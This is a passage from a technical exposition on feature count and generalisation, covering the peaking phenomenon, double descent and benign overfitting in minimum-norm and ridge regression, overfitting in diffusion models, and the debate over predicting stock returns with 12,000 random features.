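This gives 23 features for 10 examples, about 157 for 100 and about 1,350 for 1,000, with errors of 7.0%, 1.8% and 0.5%. The best number of features is always larger than the number of examples. Trunk's classifier estimates each mean separately, so the noise per feature stays the same, whereas in least squares each new column adds more noise than the one before.

Jain and colleagues report a common rule of thumb, which is to have at least ten training examples per class for every feature. By that rule, ten examples would not justify even one feature here. The rule may suit classifiers that estimate more than the means. 37steps, a website on pattern recognition, ran Trunk's problem with 25 examples per class and compared a classifier based only on the class means with a support vector machine and with Fisher's linear discriminant, which also estimates variances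 and correlations. All three got worse eventually, but the simplest had the lowest error at every number of features. The other two can respond to chance correlations in the sample, although the features are in fact independent. (Fisher's discriminant also had a sharp peak at 50 features, where there are as many features as examples. "More features than training examples" explains such peaks.)

Ignoring correlations can help even when they are real. Duin (1978), in *On the Accuracy of Statistical Pattern Recognizers*, simulated two Gaussian classes with two features, which were correlated in one of the classes. With five examples per class, a classifier that ignored the correlation had an error of 22.3%, against 27.7% for one that estimated it. With 500 per class, the classifier that ignored the correlation did worse, with an error of 19.3% against 18.1%.

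### Hughes and the peaking phenomenon

Researchers call this rise in test error after an initial fall the *peaking phenomenon*, because accuracy peaks at some number of features. Many call it the Hughes phenomenon, after an earlier analysis in *On the mean accuracy of statistical pattern recognizers* (Hughes, 1968). Hughes considered a measurement with $n$ possible values, or cells, and a classifier that estimates each cell's probability in each class by its relative frequency among the training examples. Hughes averaged the accuracy over all possible cell probabilities, treating them as equally likely, rather than fixing one problem.

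For two equally common classes, the average accuracy with 100 training examples peaks at 71.6%, with 8 cells. With 1,000 examples it peaks at 73.9%, with 23 cells. Accuracy peaks because, as the number of cells grows, more of them contain few training examples or none. With unlimited data, accuracy would rise steadily towards 75% as cells were added. Five yes-or-no features already make 32 cells, so by this analysis even 1,000 examples are too few for them.

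The analysis drew two objections. Where one class made up 80% of cases, Hughes's accuracy curves fell below the 80% that always choosing the more common class would achieve. In a 1969 comment, which Agrawala (1977) reprints with the original paper in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, Abend and Harley traced this to the use of relative frequencies as estimates of the cell probabilities. If all cell probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the right estimate for a cell with $r$ of a class's $m$ examples is $(r+1)/(m+n)$, not $r/m$. Chandrasekaran and Harley proved that with this estimate, accuracy never falls below the share of the more common class, and Hughes agreed that it should be used. But when the classes are equally common and equally represented in the sample, both estimates lead to the same decisions, so the peak remained.

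Van Campenhout (1978) raised the other, more basic objection in *On the Peaking of the Hughes Mean Recognition Accuracy*, showing that the peak comes from comparing models that are not statistically comparable. As 37steps explains, the set of problems that Hughes averaged over changes with the number of cells. Suppose a measurement has two values, and every probability $p$ of the first value is equally likely. If each value is then split in two, and every combination of probabilities for the four cells is treated as equally likely, the probability of the original first value is the sum of two cell probabilities. Its density is $6p(1-p)$, which favours values near one half and so makes the two classes more alike on the original measurement. Someone who knew every probability and used only that measurement would be right 66.7% of the time on average under the two-cell assumption, but 62.9%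 under the four-cell one. Hughes's curves therefore mix the effect of finer measurement with a change in how hard the problems are.

Trunk's example doesn't have this flaw, because adding a feature leaves the earlier features as they were.

### A learning rule that does not peak

With a consistent set of problems, the containment argument applies to learning rules as well as to single predictors. Suppose problems come from a known distribution, and we use the learning rule with the lowest average error for that distribution. Duin proves that adding a feature can't raise this average error, because a rule for $k+1$ features can give the new feature zero weight and do exactly what the best rule for $k$ features does. The proof doesn't apply to Hughes's model, where a rule for $n$ cells has no meaning for $n+1$ cells.

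Chandrasekaran's 1971 example, also in Agrawala's collection, uses independent features that take the values 0 and 1. Each feature's probability of being 1 is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each class. The training data consist of one example from the first class and none from the second, yet the average accuracy of the optimal rule tends to 100% as the number of features grows. A new member of the first class agrees with the training example on two thirds of the features on average, and a member of the second class on half. With enough features, counting agreements separates the two classes almost perfectly. Unlike Trunk's features, these don't get weaker on average, so the expected gap in agreements grows in proportion to the number of features.

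In Trunk's problem, a suitable rule is easy to derive for someone who knows how quickly the features weaken. Stopping at 23 features is one option with ten examples. It is better to keep every feature and multiply its term in the score by a weight. A term with mean $m_i$ and variance $v_i$ should get a weight proportional to $m_i/v_i$, which here is

$$w_i=\frac{N}{N+1+i}.$$

The hundredth feature then gets about a ninth of the first one's weight. In the same normal approximation as before, the error is $\Phi(-\sqrt{Q})$ with

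$$Q=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{N}{i\,(N+1+i)}.$$

Every feature adds a positive amount to $Q$, so each added feature lowers the error. With ten examples the error approaches 4.9%, compared with 7.0% for the best cut-off. It doesn't reach zero because the weights shrink the signal of the late features along with their noise.

These weights depend on the size of each mean, though not its sign, and ten examples reveal little about that size. Each estimated mean has a standard error of 0.32, while the hundredth feature's true mean is 0.1. Among 1,000 features, the largest estimation error is typically about 1.1, which exceeds the true mean of the strongest feature. A weak feature can therefore look like the strongest one by chance, just as a coin-flipper could look better than the good rule.

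37steps makes the same point about practice. Anyone who knew the order of the features would use it, but people rarely know it. When the simulation added the first 1,000 features in random order, the peak disappeared, because signal and noise then grow in proportion on average and the error keeps falling until every feature is in. But the random order also lost the low error that the strongest features give on their own. By the formula for 50 examples, the 85 strongest features give an error of 2.7% and all 1,000 give 7.7%. Ranking the features by how well each did on the training data gave good results with far fewer features than the random order, again without a systematic peak.

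Peaks in real data may thus be milder than Trunk's. Duin cites reports of peaking in the classification of hand-printed numerals and of human skeletal remains. But Reunanen warns in *A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size* that when a small set of features appears to beat the full set, it is often because researchers did not use an independent test set.

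## More features than training examples

As the number of features $p$ approaches the number of training examples $n$, the expected test error of least squares grows without limit. If we keep adding features past that point, the error falls again, sometimes below that of every smaller regression. Researchers call this shape *double descent*. Throughout the second descent, many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly, so some part of the learning rule other than training error picks one of them. Whether a larger class predicts better depends on whether that choice suits the problem.

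### Minimum-norm interpolation

With more features than examples, the equations $X\beta=\mathbf y$ normally have infinitely many solutions. Each of them *interpolates* the training data, meaning that it fits every example exactly. The usual choice is the *minimum-norm* solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients:

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min\{\lVert\beta\rVert^2 : X\beta=\mathbf y\}=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\mathbf y .$$

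Software often returns this solution by default. Gradient descent that starts from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients, so the only interpolating solution it can reach is the one that is a combination of the training inputs. Every other interpolating solution equals this one plus a vector at right angles to all the training inputs, so it is longer. Ridge regression converges to the same solution as its penalty shrinks to zero.

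Containment gives a guarantee here too. Take an interpolating solution on $p$ features, add more features and set their coefficients to zero. The result still fits every example and has the same norm. If $X'$ contains all the columns of $X$ and some new ones, then

$$\min_{X'\beta'=\mathbf y}\lVert\beta'\rVert^2\;\le\;\min_{X\beta=\mathbf y}\lVert\beta\rVert^2 .$$

This holds for every sample. Like the two inequalities at the start, it is a fact about minima over sets. It compares the sizes of coefficients, not test errors.

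### Test error on both sides of the peak

*Two models of double descent for weak features* gives the exact expected test error when the inputs are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Let $s$ be the signal in the $p$ features that the regression uses, measured as the sum of their squared true coefficients. Let $\tau^2$ be the signal in the features it leaves out. For $p\le n-2$ the formula is the one from "Adding columns to a least-squares regression". The full result is

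$$\text{test error}=\begin{cases}(\sigma^2+\tau^2)\,\dfrac{n-1}{n-p-1} & p\le n-2,\\[2ex] s\left(1-\dfrac np\right)+(\sigma^2+\tau^2)\left(1+\dfrac{n}{p-n-1}\right) & p\ge n+2.\end{cases}$$

In between, the expected error is infinite if there is any noise or omitted signal.

The lower line has two parts. The $n$ examples give information about the true coefficients only along the $n$ directions that the training inputs span, and the minimum-norm solution is zero in every other direction. With Gaussian inputs, those $n$ directions are equally likely to point anywhere in the $p$-dimensional space. On average they capture a fraction $n/p$ of the signal, and the predictor misses the rest.

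The remaining part comes from the noise. It involves the inverse of $XX^\top$ where the earlier derivation had $X^\top X$, so examples and features swap roles. The same steps give each diagonal entry of the inverse a mean of $1/(p-n-1)$. More features give each example more room to differ from the others, so smaller coefficients are enough to fit its noise. When $p=n$, there is exactly one interpolating solution, and its coefficients may have to be large. Fisher's discriminant peaks in the 37steps simulation for a similar reason, because the covariance matrix it inverts is singular or close to it.

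For a worked example, take 50 training examples, 1,000 features, a total signal of 1 and noise variance 0.2. In the *spread* case, every feature carries the same share of the signal. In the *concentrated* case, the first ten features carry all of it, and the regression adds features in that order. The formula gives these test errors:

| Features | Spread signal | Concentrated signal |
|---|---|---|
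| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 45 | 14.1 | 2.45 |
| 55 | 15.5 | 2.79 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 1.49 | 1.02 |
| 500 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

With spread signal, the regression on all 1,000 features has the lowest error in the table, and no regression on fewer than 50 features matches it. *Two models of double descent for weak features* shows that this happens whenever the ratio of signal to noise exceeds $D/(D-n-1)$, where $D$ is the total number of features. Here the ratio is 5 and the threshold is 1.05. Still, the full regression improves only slightly on a predictor that always answers zero, which has an error of 1.20. With 500 examples, the improvement would be larger, because the full regression's error would fall to 0.90.

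When the signal is concentrated, test error is 0.25 with ten features and 1.16 with 1,000. The larger class contains the ten-feature predictor, and both classes have zero approximation error. The larger class has an estimation error of 0.96, of which 0.95 comes from signal the fitted predictor misses and only 0.01 from fitting the noise exactly. Without noise, the error would be zero with ten features and 0.95 with 1,000.

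The concentrated case also shows why a smaller norm does not guarantee lower test error. After the peak, the test error falls to 0.90 at 92 features and then rises again. From 92 to 1,000 features, the expected squared norm of the solution drops from 0.79 to 0.06. The true coefficients have a squared norm of 1, so the solution moves further from them as its norm shrinks.

If the features enter in random order, the two cases have the same average error at every $p$. The advantage of the concentrated case therefore comes entirely from knowing which ten features to use. *Two models of double descent for weak features* calls adding the strongest features first "prescient" and illustrates it with 40 training examples, 100 features and squared coefficients that fall off as $1/j^2$. Its formula gives an error of about 0.12 with the 14 strongest features and 0.67 with all 100. The paper associates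 prescient selection with scientific work, where people design or select their inputs, and random selection with machine learning, where features are plentiful but individually weak.

Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal proposed the double descent curve as a general pattern in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the phenomenon at least to work by Opper three decades earlier, and stresses that it occurs in linear models as well as in neural networks.

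### When interpolation does little harm

A perfect fit to noisy data can be compatible with nearly optimal predictions. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, work out when this happens for the minimum-norm solution. They allow the inputs to have different variances in different directions. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be those variances, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and define two *effective ranks* of the directions after the first $k$:

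$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\bigl(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these have equal variances, and both are smaller otherwise. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. It separates a few strong directions from a long tail of weak ones. With the largest variance fixed at 1 and the size of the true coefficients bounded, the excess risk goes to zero if

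$$\frac{r_0}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\to0 .$$

The condition on $r_0$ keeps the total variance small enough for the sample to reveal the signal. The condition on $k^*$ requires far fewer strong directions than examples, as in ordinary least squares. The condition on $R_{k^*}$ requires many more weak directions than examples, so that the solution can spread the noise thinly over directions that hardly affect predictions. Bartlett and colleagues show that the conditions are also close to necessary, with a gap of a logarithmic factor only in the condition on $r_0$. The theorem assumes that the best predictor is linear and that neither the inputs nor the noise has heavy tails.

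With 1,000 equal variances and 50 training examples, $r_0/n$ is 20, so the example above is far from benign. But $n/R_0$ is only 0.05, which is small, as the noise condition requires. These values are consistent with the estimation error, which comes mostly from lost signal and very little from noise.

A change of units is enough to repair the concentrated case. Divide the 990 useless features by ten, which reduces their variance to 0.01, and leave the ten useful ones alone. The hypothesis class is exactly the same as before. Now $r_0/n$ is 0.4, $k^*/n$ is 0.2 and $n/R_{k^*}$ is still 0.05, provided that the unspecified constant $b$ is below 19.8. These values are only moderately small, but the effect on the test error is large. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, use a large-sample formula that, for minimum-norm regression, reads

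$$\text{test error}\approx\frac{\sigma^2+\sum_i(1-L_i)^2\lambda_i\beta_i^2}{1-\frac1n\sum_i L_i^2},\qquad L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the number that makes the $L_i$ add up to $n$. For equal variances it gives 1.16, the same as the exact result. After the change of units it gives 0.28, close to the 0.25 of the regression on ten features alone.

Simon and colleagues call $L_i$ the learnability of direction $i$. The learnabilities have a fixed sum equal to the number of training examples, which is 50 here. With equal variances, each of the 1,000 features has a learnability of 0.05, so the solution recovers about 5% of each useful coefficient. After the change of units, the learnability is 0.82 for each useful feature and 0.04 for each useless one. The minimum-norm solution relies more on features with a large scale because they need smaller coefficients to have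 the same effect. In ordinary least squares with $p<n$, by contrast, rescaling a column changes its coefficient but not the predictions.

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, illustrate this by fitting noisy samples of a smooth function with Legendre polynomials, whose average size falls with their degree in the standard scaling. The minimum-norm solution therefore fits as much as possible with low-degree polynomials and uses high-degree ones mainly to fit the remaining noise. In a test on three target functions, the number of polynomials had to be tuned carefully below the peak, but above it any sufficiently large number worked well. The scaling had no effect below the peak and a moderate effect above it. Lavie and colleagues also describe two worse outcomes. Overfitting is "tempered" if the predictor is roughly right but clearly worse for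 having fitted the noise, and "catastrophic" if it is wrong almost everywhere, as it is at the peak.

Bartlett and colleagues show that, for a fixed, infinite sequence of variances of the form $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, benign overfitting occurs if and only if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$, so the variances must fall just fast enough to have a finite sum. It occurs under much broader conditions if the number of weak directions can grow with the sample. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends the guarantees to solutions that minimise other norms, again provided that certain effective ranks are large. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can lead to very different conclusions, for instance when the learning rule minimises the sum of absolute coefficients.

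### Tuned ridge regression and correct priors

The peak comes from requiring an exact fit when only large coefficients can provide one. Ridge regression minimises $\lVert \mathbf y-X\beta\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$, so it accepts a worse fit to the training data in exchange for smaller coefficients. If we choose $\lambda$ separately for each number of features to minimise the expected test error, the peak disappears. Under some conditions, the error then never rises as features are added.

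A Bayesian argument shows why. Suppose the true coefficients are all independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $v$, and the inputs are independent Gaussians as before. A person who knows this, but sees only $p$ of the features, gets the lowest average error from ridge regression with $\lambda=(\sigma^2+\tau^2)/v$, where $\tau^2$ is the average omitted signal. By Duin's argument about optimal rules, discussed earlier with Trunk's classifier, seeing one more feature can't make this person's best prediction worse on average, since they could ignore it. That best prediction again comes from ridge regression with the appropriate $\lambda$.

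The argument averages over many problems, but a practitioner has only one. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* and prove a result for every fixed set of true coefficients. In their setting, the inputs are independent Gaussians with equal variance, and a model of size $d$ uses only a random $d$-dimensional projection of them. With the best $\lambda$ for each size, the expected test error never increases with $d$, for any number of examples and any noise level.

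The projection must be random so that every direction of the true coefficient vector is equally likely relative to the model's features, as the prior in the Bayesian argument assumes. The expected error of ridge regression depends on the coefficients only through the averages of their squares and products, so averaging over projections gives the same expected error as averaging over the prior.

The spread case of the example behaves in the same way, because each feature there carries the same signal. The concentrated case doesn't. A large-sample approximation gives these errors for the best $\lambda$ at each size:

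| Features | Spread signal, tuned ridge | Concentrated signal, tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.200 | 0.25 |
| 45 | 1.198 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.196 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 1.192 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 1.180 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.159 | 1.16 |

When the signal is spread out, the error falls at every step, though only by 0.04 in total. Tuning also removes the peak when the signal is concentrated, but the error still more than quadruples between 10 and 1,000 features. Nakkiran and colleagues' formula for the tuned error on the full set of inputs depends on the true coefficients only through the sum of their squares, so the regression on 1,000 features does no better when the signal is concentrated than when it is spread out.

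This does not conflict with the theorem, because the first ten features are not a random projection. The equal penalty amounts to a mistaken prior belief that all 1,000 coefficients are about the same size. Someone with a correct prior would penalise the first ten coefficients lightly and the other 990 so heavily that they stay at zero. Their error would be about 0.25 with any number of features from ten upwards. Dividing the useless features by ten roughly made the same correction, by multiplying the effective penalty on them by a hundred. A larger class therefore need not raise test error if the learning rule penalises the added features appropriately, but this often requires more than a single tuned number.

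Simon and colleagues extend the result to *random feature regression*, which is ridge regression on features of the form $g(w,x)$, where $x$ is the input and the parameters $w$ are drawn at random, as in a two-layer neural network with a frozen first layer. With the best penalty, test error falls as the number of random features grows, whatever function is being learned, so an infinitely wide network of this kind has the lowest test error. All the random features come from the same distribution, so the first ten are no more useful on average than any other ten. Simon and colleagues' derivation treats certain functions of the inputs as if they were Gaussian, an assumption they support with experiments on real data. "Predicting stock returns with 12,000 random features" covers a well-known application to finance.

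They find that some tasks require a close fit to the training data. If the variances and the signal fall off as suitable power laws, a model can reach near-optimal test error only if its training error is far below its test error. Standard image data sets behave this way under ridge regression with a convolutional kernel, a measure of similarity that comes from convolutional networks. This requirement cannot hold for every task, they add, because any fitting does harm if the answers are pure noise.

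Neural networks have no comparable theorem, but experiments point the same way. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With little or no penalty on the squared weights, the test error had a peak. With the best penalty for each width, it fell almost steadily. No single penalty was best for all widths, so someone who keeps the penalty fixed while enlarging the network may still run into the peak. (This penalty is closely related to weight decay, which returns in "Larger language models trained on a fixed text".)

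Tuning does not always prevent additional examples from increasing the error either. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a problem with two inputs, one of which is rare and has very noisy answers. When the sample grows from one example to two, the expected error of optimally tuned ridge regression rises slightly, from just under 8.16 to just over 8.17, because the same penalty applies to both inputs although the noisy one needs much more shrinkage.

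The Bayesian argument also suggests averaging over many plausible predictors. For linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, this average is a ridge solution, but for neural networks it has to be approximated. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) approximates it for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 by running a noisy form of gradient descent several times and averaging the predicted probabilities. With 20% of the training labels replaced by random ones, individually trained networks showed the usual peak in test loss, while the average showed no pronounced peak.

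The contrast was sharper when all the labels were random. Near the peak, the individual networks had a mean loss of 8.66, while the average had a loss of 2.30, the same as giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. The individual networks made confident predictions about random labels. The experiment supports the view that using only one interpolating network causes much of the peak, but the averaging only approximates the Bayesian answer. Cheng and Spiegel also say that double descent still lacks a full explanation.

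### What the horizontal axis counts

Double-descent plots usually show test error against the number of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues report an objection by Curth and colleagues (2023), who argue that the number of parameters is the wrong measure of capacity for several learning methods. If we plot the error against an effective number of parameters instead, the curve has the classical U shape. Their argument does not cover deep learning.

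In the example, noise in the training answers adds $\sigma^2p/(n-p-1)$ to the expected test error if $p<n$, and $\sigma^2n/(p-n-1)$ if $p>n$. By this measure, which is only one possible choice, minimum-norm regression on 100 features is about as sensitive to noise as least squares on 25, and minimum-norm regression on 1,000 features is about as sensitive as least squares on two or three. On an axis that uses this measure, adding features moves the regression to the left once $p$ exceeds $n$.

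This recount makes the second descent less puzzling, since the drop in error no longer seems to come from ever more flexible fits. But the 1,000-feature regression is still not equivalent to a small one. When the signal is spread across the features, least squares on two or three of them has an error between 1.25 and 1.28, compared with 1.16 for the interpolating solution, which uses them all. The 1,000-feature class also still contains the smaller ones, and the person choosing between models still has to decide how many features to include.

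### Appeals to simplicity

If effective flexibility falls as the class grows, large models may predict well because they find simpler solutions. This explanation requires simpler predictors to have lower risk, and Sterkenburg and colleagues, who examine explanations of this kind, know of no theorem that shows this. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* notes that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible while fitting the training data about equally well. Explanations of this kind start from the fact that a learning rule must prefer some interpolating predictors to others, and they identify this as a preference for simple ones, where "simple" may mean a small norm, smoothness or a short description. Since a larger class contains the smaller one, its simplest interpolating predictor is at least as simple as the smaller class's.

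Sterkenburg and colleagues contrast this with uniform convergence, which does connect a kind of simplicity to prediction. That simplicity is the low capacity of a whole class, so the guarantee also covers a small class of complicated predictors. They argue that norm-based bounds, which seem to apply to individual predictors, use the norm to pick out a class, and that these bounds are typically vacuous for interpolating networks. Compression-based bounds also seem to apply to individual predictors, but they are tight only if the predictors that fit the data have short descriptions in a code chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about the problem.

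The regression example supports them. In the concentrated case, the norm falls and the test error rises as the number of features grows from 92 to 1,000. The change of units shows that which predictor is simplest also depends on the description. The same predictors were available after the change, but a different one became the minimum-norm solution, and the test error fell from 1.16 to 0.28.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to close the gap. One could assume that the world is simple, assume that people collect data in ways that produce simple patterns, or defend the preference separately for each field of application. They endorse none of these. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is closest to the last option, because its conditions on the variances of the inputs and the size of the true coefficients may hold for one data set and fail for another.

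### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images, sound and video, are an example of the preference leading to the wrong target. Training adds random noise to each example and fits a network to predict that noise from the noisy example. Solving this regression problem amounts to learning the *score*, which indicates how to change a noisy image to make it more probable. The model turns pure noise into a new image by following the score in small steps. A finite training set also has an *empirical score*, which would be the correct score if the training images were the only images in existence. A model that follows the empirical score reproduces its training images.

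Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, prove that a network of any architecture can't be close to both scores at low noise levels unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. They also compare linear score networks with linear regression. In regression with fewer examples than dimensions, the training data leave many directions undetermined, and the minimum-norm rule sets the coefficients there to zero. In a diffusion model, the added noise reaches every direction. The training objective therefore has a single best linear predictor, so no rule is needed to choose among equally good ones. As the network grows, the test error follows a U-shaped curve without a second descent. In an experiment on a subset of CIFAR-10, small networks produced poor images, medium ones produced good new images, and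 large ones copied the training set.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, do find a peak in test error when training uses a fixed number $m$ of noisy versions of each of the $n$ examples. In a random feature model with $p$ features, the error starts to rise at about $p=n$, peaks at $p=nm$ and then falls. With $m=1$, the problem is ordinary regression, and the error after the peak drops below its earlier minimum. With larger $m$, even $m=2$, it levels off above that minimum. Beyond the peak, the variance of the predictions shrinks as it does in regression, but the bias grows because training leads towards the empirical score. Networks trained on small grey-scale photographs of faces showed the same pattern.

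The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Farghly and colleagues average over the added noise exactly, which corresponds to an infinite $m$, and Urfin and colleagues also find no peak in that limit. In practice, $m$ is roughly the number of passes through the training data, often a thousand or more, so the peak occurs at model sizes few people reach. Both papers conclude that fitting the training objective too closely does serious harm and that making the network larger doesn't fix this.

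They also agree that stopping training early helps. Farghly and colleagues found that the test error of early-stopped networks did not grow with their size. In the experiments of Urfin and colleagues, it fell steadily as the networks grew, as did the test error of their random feature model with the best ridge penalty at each size. However, a standard measure of image quality, which compares generated images with real ones, still showed double descent in their early-stopped networks. Urfin and colleagues suspect that test error is an imperfect guide to image quality, and that choosing the stopping time by the quality measure itself would remove the peak.

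## Predicting stock returns with 12,000 random features

Finance researchers still disagree about whether a larger model performs better when the data contain very little signal. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2022; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou predicted the monthly return of the US stock market from regressions with up to 12,000 features and only 12 training examples. They reported that performance rises with the number of features. Critics answer that the average of the last 12 returns does about as well. The class of regressions with an intercept includes that average, so the dispute is about whether any other predictor in the class does better.

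### The design

The inputs are 15 monthly series, including the dividend–price ratio, inflation, interest rates and the previous month's market return. Kelly and colleagues turn them into *random Fourier features*. Draw a vector $\omega$ of 15 independent standard normal numbers and compute

$$\sin(2\,\omega^\top x)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(2\,\omega^\top x)$$

from a month's inputs $x$. Each draw gives two features, so 6,000 draws give 12,000. The draws stay fixed and the regression fits only the coefficients, as in the random feature regression of the previous section. Further draws leave the old features in place, so each larger class contains the smaller ones.

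These features measure how similar two months are. For inputs $x$ and $x'$, the products of the two features add up to $\cos(2\,\omega^\top(x-x'))$, and the average of this over all possible draws is

$$k(x,x')=e^{-2\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}.$$

The *Gaussian kernel* is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. Nagel (2025) points out in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that people normally use random Fourier features to approximate a kernel with less computation on large data sets. With 12 months of data, one can compute the kernel directly, and with 12,000 features the regression is already very close to its kernel limit.

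Each month, the regression uses the latest 12 months to forecast the next return. A timing strategy then invests an amount proportional to the forecast $\pi$ and earns $\pi R$, where $R$ is the market's return above the risk-free rate. Researchers judge such strategies by the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation, and by *alpha*, the part of the average return that exposure to the market does not explain. In *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) reports an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 for the largest models and an alpha with a $t$-statistic of 2.9. The strategy's volatility peaks at about 12 features and then falls, consistent with double descent. Kelly recommends using as many nonlinear functions of plausible inputs as one can compute, but says explicitly that this does not justify adding arbitrary predictors.

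The supporting theory assumes that predictive power is spread evenly over the features on average. This assumption is reasonable for random draws and resembles the condition under which tuned ridge regression never gets worse as features are added. But the theory compares large random-feature models with smaller ones. It also sets the mean return to zero, so it leaves out the benefit of a constant forecast.

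Profit and test error can also disagree. The expected squared error of a forecast is

$$\mathbb E(R-\pi)^2=\mathbb E R^2-2\,\mathbb E[\pi R]+\mathbb E\pi^2 .$$

The strategy makes money on average if $\mathbb E[\pi R]$ is positive. Its forecasts have a lower test error than a forecast of zero only if $\mathbb E[\pi R]$ exceeds half of $\mathbb E\pi^2$, so forecasts that have the right sign but are too large can make money and still have a higher test error than a forecast of zero. A constant positive forecast also makes money, because stocks have gone up on average.

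### Putting the average back into the class

With an intercept, the model is $R=\beta_0+S^\top\beta+\varepsilon$, where $S$ holds the random features. If all the slopes in $\beta$ are zero, least squares sets the intercept to the mean of the training returns. The model then forecasts the historical average, a standard benchmark that has been hard to beat. Kelly and colleagues left the intercept out, so their model forecasts a return of zero when the slopes are zero.

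*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restores the intercept without penalising it. The paper proves that if the features have no predictive power, the best ridge penalty is infinite. The forecast is then the historical average, and its test error tends to the noise variance as the numbers of features and months grow in proportion. The Bayesian formula for the best penalty in the previous section gives the same answer, because it divides by the variance of the true coefficients, which is zero here.

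Their theorem is about large samples, but a short calculation covers 12 months too. The forecast for a month with features $s$ is $\bar R+(s-\bar S)^\top\hat\beta$, where bars denote training averages. The fitted slopes depend on the returns only through their deviations from $\bar R$. If the noise is independent of the features and across months, with constant variance, these deviations are uncorrelated with $\bar R$, so with zero true slopes and $T$ months

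$$\text{test error}=\sigma^2\Bigl(1+\frac1T\Bigr)+\mathbb E\bigl[\bigl((s-\bar S)^\top\hat\beta\bigr)^2\bigr].$$

The last term can't be negative, and it is zero only when the penalty removes the slopes altogether. Real returns don't meet these conditions exactly, because their volatility changes and one input is a past return.

Guo and colleagues then tested the model on returns from 1931 to 2020. They measured accuracy by the *out-of-sample $R^2$*, which is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to that of the 12-month average. The unpenalised model with 12,000 features had an $R^2$ of about −0.01, so its squared error was about 1% higher than that of the average. Test error fell as features were added beyond the peak, but it stayed above the error of the 12-month average. Size therefore appeared to help only because the very large models were compared with bad medium-sized ones.

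Choosing the penalty by cross-validation also gave an $R^2$ of −0.01. The procedure selected the largest available penalty, $10^9$, in 47.68% of months. Guo and colleagues take this as support for zero slopes, but it is weak evidence because a very weak signal would give nearly the same figure. Each penalty is chosen by its error in a single validation month, after fitting to the other 11. If the true slopes are zero, the fitted slopes are noise and move the forecast towards that month's return about half the time, in which case some smaller penalty gives a lower validation error. The largest penalty should therefore be selected in somewhat under half of months, as it was.

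Their test with randomised predictors is more informative. At each date, they replaced the 12-month block of features with a randomly chosen block from another time and left the returns unchanged. This preserves how the features move from month to month but breaks their link to the returns. Over 100 repetitions, the Sharpe ratio was mostly between 0.42 and 0.44. The real predictors gave 0.43, at the 33rd percentile. The intercept alone achieves 0.43, so the Sharpe ratio can show little difference between real and randomised predictors. But the real predictors were also at the bottom of the range for $R^2$.

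The profits for the full period show how much depends on the intercept:

| Forecast | Sharpe ratio | $t$ of alpha | $t$ of alpha, also controlling for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month average | 0.43 | 2.70 | – |
| 12,000 features with intercept, no penalty | 0.45 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| 12,000 features with intercept, cross-validated penalty | 0.43 | 2.82 | 0.69 |
| 12,000 features without intercept, no penalty | 0.40 | 2.96 | 1.88 |
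| The same, with centred features | 0.18 | 1.67 | 1.45 |

Holding the market had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51. The last column shows whether the strategy earns anything beyond what the market and a strategy based on the 12-month average together explain. With an intercept, it earns almost nothing more.

Leaving out the intercept matters less than one might expect, because many of the inputs hardly change within a year. Features built from these inputs are almost constant, so a combination of them can replace the missing intercept. Centring the features by subtracting each one's 12-month mean prevents this, and the Sharpe ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.18. However, the average does not fully explain the original version. A $t$-statistic of 1.88 is just short of the usual 5% threshold, and the two strategies' returns have a correlation of only 0.38.

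### Effective degrees of freedom

A regression with 12,000 coefficients and a huge penalty behaves like a model with one parameter. *Effective degrees of freedom* put a number on this by measuring how strongly the fitted values follow the training answers:

$$\text{EDF}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Cov}(R_t,\hat R_t).$$

A forecast fixed in advance has none, the historical average has one, and least squares on $d$ columns has $d$. For ridge regression with an unpenalised intercept, the formula becomes

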